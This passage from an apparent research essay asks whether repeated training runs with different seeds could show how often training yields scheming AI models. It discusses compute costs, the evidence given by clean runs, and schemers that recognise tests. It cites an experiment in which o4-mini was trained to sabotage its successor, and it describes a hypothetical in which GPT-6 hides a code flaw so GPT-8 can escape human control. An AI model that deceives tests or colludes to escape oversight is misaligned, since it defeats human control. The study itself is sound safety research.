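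A compromise that takes less compute would be to copy a model shortly before pretraining ends and finish each copy separately. Even such a late split can affect how the copies turn out. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), copies of a model that finished pretraining on different kinds of text were statistically indistinguishable after the first stage of post-training. After the second, most differed clearly from the one that had finished on safety text. But the researchers chose different texts on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how much difference a change of seed would make. Copies split this late would also share any goal that had formed before the split.

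### The price of repeated pretraining

Independent runs require repeating pretraining, and each of Madaan and colleagues' runs took about 15,300 processor-hours on A100 graphics chips. At that rate, 299 runs would take about 4.6 million hours and 1,497 runs about 23 million, not counting post-training or testing. These totals may be too low for a model of 7 billion weights, since the 6.9-billion-weight model in *Pythia* took 33,500 hours.

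Larger models take far more computing time to train. *Apertus* (2025) reports that pretraining an open model with 70 billion weights used about 6 million processor-hours on newer hardware. Its developers estimate that the run would take about 90 days on 4,096 processors. Repeating it 299 times on the same machine would take about 74 years.

The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million weights, took 510 GPU-hours to train, so 299 runs of it would use about as much compute as ten of Madaan and colleagues' runs. But a model that small could not scheme, so researchers would learn nothing from finding no schemers among them. The limit on $p$ applies only to the recipe that produced the runs, and changing the model's size, data or objective makes a new recipe with its own $p$.

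Even research on pretraining methods rarely repeats runs. *SPICE* (2026), which tests a way to spread pretraining over many machines, ran each setup with one seed and used the rest of its budget for tuning. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that independent repeats are uncommon for models with 1 to 8 billion weights. It used three seeds for most of its comparisons, and in one setup with 1.3 billion weights, one of the three runs failed to converge.

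If a developer pretrains at full scale once and deploys the result, a 1% chance that a training run produces a schemer means a 1% chance that every deployed copy is a schemer.

### What a few clean runs can rule out

A few runs can't rule out rare schemers, but they can test the strict version of the counting argument, which implies that nearly every run should yield a schemer.

The table gives the chance that five independent runs would all look clean, for different values of $p$ and $s$.

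| Share of runs that yield a schemer | Tests catch 90% of schemers | Tests catch 20% of schemers |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | less than 0.01% | 33% |
| 25% | 28% | 77% |
| 1% | 96% | 99% |

With good tests, five clean runs of a model capable of scheming would be very strong evidence against the strict argument. If 99% of runs yielded schemers, even two runs would both come out clean only about 1.2% of the time. With tests that catch one schemer in five, it would take 14 runs to bring the chance of seeing only clean runs below 5%. Neither result would do much to distinguish a recipe that never yields schemers from one that yields them 1% of the time.

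If researchers confirmed a schemer among their first five runs, they could be fairly confident that the rate was at least 1%, because a lower rate would produce at least one schemer in five runs less than 5% of the time.

How much such results should change Carlsmith's estimate of about 25% depends on what he means by it. He might think that a quarter of seeds lead to schemers, or that there is a 25% chance that nearly all of them do and a 75% chance that almost none do. On the second view, if a test that catches 90% of schemers found nothing in a single run, the estimate for the next run would fall from 25% to about 3%. On the first view, it would stay at 25%.

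The table also treats each test as a separate chance to catch a schemer, but schemers from one recipe may all recognise the same test. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a test catches 90% of this recipe's schemers and a 50% chance that it catches none. If five runs all produced schemers, all five would pass about 50% of the time. If detection were independent at the same average rate of 45%, they would all pass about 5% of the time. Training 500 runs instead of five would not bring the first figure below 50%, because the test might not work on any of them.

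Researchers could check a test on models they have deliberately given a hidden goal. Apollo Research did something similar when it trained o4-mini to sabotage its successor and then trained it against covert actions. The second round of training largely suppressed the goal, but further probing found cases in which the model broke its rules to pursue it. The researchers did not try to make this model resist training or deceive its trainers, so a test that caught it might still miss a schemer that arose by chance.

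## Does variation between seeds support the counting argument?

Suppose researchers had ten independent training runs of a model capable of scheming, and tests good enough to tell whether any two of the resulting models had the same goal. Would ten different goals support the counting argument, and would ten matching goals refute it? The existing seed studies used much weaker models, but they are relevant to both questions.

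### The case from runs that differ

In the mazes, agents that differed only in their training seed were equally skilled but went to different objects. Repeating a language model's pretraining on the same text changed which harmful requests it refused. The data therefore did not fix these outcomes.

Chance and inductive bias must therefore partly determine what a model favours, and neither is inherently tied to what developers want. Training on broad, open-ended tasks presumably constrains a model's goals less than training on a maze does. The intended goal is one of a great many that would fit the training data, so if runs with different seeds are spread among those goals, most will miss the intended one, and many of the others would lead a model to scheme.

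The last step of the argument is the weak one, because it assumes that runs scatter over the whole range of conceivable goals. The maze agents differed mainly in which feature of the training object they followed, such as its shape or colour. The goal of collecting as many lines as possible over all future mazes would also have fitted their training, but agents that small could hardly have formed it.

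### The case from runs that agree

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a 2024 essay by Belrose and Quintin Pope for the AI Optimists blog, argues the opposite case, starting with a parody of the counting argument. A network must compute a fairly specific function to do well on new data, whereas a network that only memorises its training examples can do anything on other inputs. There are therefore "more" networks that memorise, and by the logic of the strict counting argument, training should produce one of them.

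Their example is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems, and about $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions that answer all 992 training problems correctly. Nearly all of these functions fail on the other problems, but real networks learn to add.

By the same reasoning, a function drawn evenly from all those that fit the training data would label new sentence pairs at random. With three possible labels, two such functions would match on a third of the pairs. The 100 copies of BERT, trained with different seeds, matched on 93.1% of them.

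The differences between runs also look nothing like the result of a uniform random draw. Networks that answered at random would score close to 50% on the sentences with subject and object swapped, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points on a test of 1,000 questions. The copies of BERT scored from 0% to 66%, which suggests that they followed different but fairly consistent rules.

Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for fitting the training data while failing on other examples. These networks got almost every training example right but scored below 53% on the test, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, although the bad networks were often close by in the space of possible weights. On this view, training selects so strongly that the size of the set it selects from hardly matters. Carlsmith makes a similar point about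 counting in general, noting that almost no arrangement of car parts is a car, yet people can still build cars.

The parody defeats a counting argument about functions, but it is weaker against the counting argument for scheming. Good performance on new problems separates networks that add from networks that memorise, but it does not separate honest models from schemers, because a schemer would also add four-digit numbers correctly. In his reply to the essay, Carlsmith asks what property training is supposed to favour that schemers lack, since a schemer pursues the same goal on training data and on new data.

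### Three hypotheses

Agreement between runs can be a good or a bad sign, though both cases treat it as good and scatter as bad. Training may be *tight around the intended goal*, so that nearly every run ends up with the goal its developers wanted, or *tight around an unintended goal*, so that nearly every run ends up with the same wrong one. If training is *loose*, different runs end up with different goals. Training in the coin game was tight around an unintended goal, because the agents moved to the right whatever the seed.

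Suppose that, before the experiment, someone gives these hypotheses probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Suppose also that "tight" means that 99% of seeds lead to one goal, so ten runs all agree with probability $0.99^{10}\approx 0.9$. If "loose" means that 80% of seeds lead to one goal and the rest to another, ten runs all agree with probability of about $0.8^{10}\approx 0.1$. The overall probability of agreement is

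$$0.4\times0.9 + 0.2\times0.9 + 0.4\times0.1 = 0.58,$$

and dividing each term by 0.58 gives the updated probabilities:

| Hypothesis | Before | Chance that ten runs agree | After ten runs agree | After ten runs do not all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight around the intended goal | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.095 |
| Tight around an unintended goal | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.048 |
| Loose | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.857 |

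Agreement nearly eliminates the loose hypothesis. But the intended goal is still twice as likely as an unintended one, as it was before the experiment, because both tight hypotheses predict agreement equally well. After 20 matching runs, the probability of the loose hypothesis would fall below 1%, and the odds between the other two would still be two to one.

Agreement between runs can even make an unintended goal more likely. If a loose recipe gives the intended goal in 80% of runs, the chance that the next run has an unintended goal rises from 28% to about 32% after ten runs agree. If a loose recipe gives the intended goal in only 20% of runs, that chance falls from 52% to about 37%. Agreement shifts probability from the loose hypothesis to the two tight ones, which together imply a one-third chance of an unintended goal. It therefore lowers the chance of an unintended goal only if a loose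 recipe would have given one more than a third of the time.

The prior probability of an unintended goal should not be negligible. *You Are What You Eat* argues that learners may favour simpler patterns, based on Bayesian theory, which can sometimes favour a simple model over a more accurate but more complex one. But the argument gives no estimate of how often this would lead to a dangerous goal.

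Evidence can shift the odds only if it comes from a situation where the intended goal and its rival lead to different actions. Moving the coin was such a test. If the runs agree, researchers need to test only one of them this way, though a schemer that recognised the test could pass it.

### Sampling outcomes instead of counting goals

Each run in a seed study is a draw from the training recipe's outcome distribution, so the share of runs that become schemers directly estimates how likely the recipe is to produce one. This doesn't require separate estimates of $N_S$, the number of schemers that score well, or $w_S$, the average chance that training picks any one of them. Suppose one run in ten becomes a schemer, so the odds are roughly one to nine. Splitting "wants paperclips" into "wants steel paperclips" and "wants brass paperclips", and doing the same for every other schemer's goal, doubles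 $N_S$. The odds stay the same, so $w_S$ must halve. Once researchers know the odds, counting the goals does not improve the prediction.

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake in counting to the *principle of indifference*, the rule that outcomes deserve equal probability if there is no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the outcomes. If the only two outcomes are that an event happens and that it doesn't, every event has a 50% chance. The principle works for dice because manufacturers design them to be fair. For a die of unknown shape, it makes sense to roll it and see how it lands, and repeated training runs are the equivalent of those rolls.

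Some commenters on the essay wanted to keep the idea of a count but change what is counted. Belrose asked them which measure they meant when they said there were "lots of ways" for a model to have some property. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, answered that the right measure is the one training produces, including the random starting weights. Seed studies sample from this measure, which is the outcome distribution. Belrose regards any claim about how much of the measure belongs to a class of networks as empirical.

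Belrose has since worked on estimating one such measure. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) starts from a trained network and estimates how much of the space of possible weights behaves almost exactly like it. For a Pythia model with 31 million weights, the chance that random starting weights would behave like the trained model is about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. Scherlis and Belrose also found that networks that overfit and generalise badly occupy smaller volumes than networks that generalise well.

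Counting volumes of weights instead of functions therefore changes the prediction from poor generalisation to good. Scherlis and Belrose find it reasonable that training reaches each low-loss region about as often as its volume suggests, though they think the strongest version of this idea is probably false for real networks. If they are right, repeated runs and volume estimates are two ways of measuring how often training reaches a region. But each volume estimate starts from one trained network, so comparing schemers with honest models would require examples of both and a way to add up all the regions each class occupies.

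### Where the variation falls

Scatter between runs supports the first premise of the counting argument, that the data leave many goals open. It doesn't support the second, that training probably picks a goal that leads to scheming. Consider two imaginary recipes, each tested with five seeds:

| Seed | Goal under recipe A | Goal under recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | gold coins in this episode | gold coins over all time |
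| 2 | round gold things in this episode | paperclips over all time |
| 3 | shiny things in this episode | staples over all time |
| 4 | the sound a coin makes in this episode | happiness over all time |
| 5 | reward in this episode | as many copies of itself as possible |

Each recipe produces a different goal with every seed. None of the models from recipe A is a schemer, because none has a goal that extends beyond the episode. All five from recipe B have such goals, so they could be schemers if they understand their situation and expect scheming to work. The goals vary equally under both recipes, but scheming depends on whether they extend beyond the episode.

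Hubinger gives a reason to expect something like recipe B. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, he imagines a model that has learned rough stand-ins for its developers' goal and then comes to understand its training. A small change to the weights could extend one of those stand-ins into a long-term goal. The model would immediately perform as well as its understanding allows, because doing well in training would be the best way to serve that goal. Any other long-term goal would work as well, so training would put almost no pressure on the model to change the one it has. If he is right, each run would keep whichever stand-in it happened to learn early on, and the runs would all produce schemers but with different goals.

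Carlsmith raises the related possibility that the path SGD takes through the possible models doesn't matter if SGD directly favours or disfavours schemers. The models from different runs might then all be schemers, or all be non-schemers, even if they differed in every other way.

### What the disputants expect

Belrose and Pope think deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalise as people want, and they put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. They don't mention seeds, but their view implies that repeated runs should consistently produce models that don't scheme, even if the models differ in other ways.

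In his talk, Hubinger leans slightly towards the view that similar runs converge on essentially the same solution, but he argues that a deceptive model is the likely outcome either way. A deceptive model's one clear disadvantage is the extra reasoning it must do. Ten matching runs would therefore surprise neither Hubinger nor Belrose and Pope, but Hubinger would expect the models to be deceptive, while Belrose and Pope would expect them not to be.

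In the comments on the essay, Hubinger objected that it counted functions, whereas he counts the programs that compute them. Many programs compute a function that fits a straight line to some data, because any amount of irrelevant code can be added to the shortest one. A function that memorises each point needs a longer program to begin with, so fewer programs of any given length compute it. Counting programs therefore correctly predicts that networks will find the line. Belrose replied that this reasoning comes from an idealised learning procedure that nobody can run, and that nothing guarantees it carries over to neural networks. Hubinger said that he had no airtight proof that deception is likely in neural networks and was more optimistic about evidence from experiments.

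Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in the same thread that serious versions of the argument never assumed that all goals are equally likely. In his version, a capable network has to make many long-range predictions to do well, and each of these could become something it wants, but it needs only one internal quantity that tracks reward almost perfectly. If training attached the model's motivation to one of its internal quantities more or less at random, that quantity would probably be a long-range prediction. Greenblatt put the chance of spontaneous scheming at about 25% for the period before AI makes humans obsolete. He didn't discuss seeds either, though his argument seems to imply that different seeds would produce schemers with different long-term goals.

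Greenblatt also criticised Hubinger's calculation for assuming that only one non-scheming goal would earn enough reward. Many quantities might track reward closely, and a model that wanted one of those would be neither perfectly aligned nor a schemer. Recipe A would produce many such models.

Carlsmith, who doesn't mention seeds in his reply, concedes that the hazy counting argument would once have led people to take overfitting seriously, and he doesn't think that would have been unreasonable. He returns to Bob and the restaurants, adding that the town has far more cinemas than golf courses, yet Bob spent his free time playing golf. This shows that Bob doesn't choose at random, but it helps little in guessing where he had dinner. Similarly, we can tell from networks not overfitting that SGD strongly favors some solutions, but not whether it favors schemers. Carlsmith would give counting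 arguments less weight if someone had direct evidence on that question.

Most seed studies so far show how training resolves ambiguity in mazes, sentence pairs and sums. Their results may be a poor guide to how training would choose between long-term goals in a model that understands its own training.

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a follow-up to Hubinger's talk, asks directly whether "deceptiveness" and "goal" would vary between random seeds in more capable models. Its authors remain mostly agnostic. In the comments, one reader suggested that some training processes are sensitive to such details and others are not. One of the authors agreed and added that developers might be able to choose between the two kinds of process. The results from the two mazes with different backgrounds are consistent with this suggestion, since changing the background altered how much the seed mattered.

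### Shared goals and cooperation without a deal

If repeated runs of a training recipe produce the same goal, successive AI systems may also share a goal, which affects what a schemer could achieve. In one of Carlsmith's scenarios, a model called GPT-6 can't escape human control, but it can hide a flaw in some code that a later model, GPT-8, could use to escape. GPT-6 has little reason to help a model with different goals unless it expects something in return. But if it expects GPT-8 to share its goal because their architecture and training data are similar, it has a reason to help without any deal.

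One of Carlsmith's reasons for doubting that models will scheme is that a schemer's goal might not survive training. Shared goals would also weaken this reason, because a model that expects its successors to have the same goal anyway does not need its own copy to survive.

How likely a successor is to share the goal depends on how the runs scatter. If a share $p_g$ of runs ends up with goal $g$, two independent runs have the same goal with probability

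$$\sum_g p_g^2.$$

The chance that two randomly chosen runs produce models with the same goal is 98% if one goal appears in 99% of runs, 68% if two goals split the runs 80 to 20, and 10% if ten goals are equally common. In the last case, a model that helped a model from another run would usually be helping one with a different goal.

The case for cooperation without a deal would then be much weaker. Models with different goals could still try to bargain, but GPT-6 would have to act before GPT-8 existed, and GPT-8 could then escape without returning the favour. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested that advanced AIs could solve this problem by predicting each other's reasoning. Carlsmith doubts that models only somewhat more capable than humans could do this in a world that humans still control.

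Carlsmith expects GPT-6's values to be at least much closer to GPT-8's than to a given human's. He thinks variants fine-tuned from a single base model might also have much in common, which fits the finding that such variants refuse nearly the same requests. But he also thinks different kinds of training could make AI values diverge more than human values do. He considers similar values between AIs one of the most worrying of the less familiar reasons a model might scheme.

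Seed studies can only partly test whether goals persist from one model generation to the next, because GPT-6 and GPT-8 would come from different recipes. If ten runs of one recipe produced ten different goals, two models from different recipes would probably not share a goal either. But if all ten runs produced the same goal, a change of data or training method could still give the next model a different one. For a fuller test, researchers would have to repeat the runs with the recipe changed as much as developers usually change it between models.
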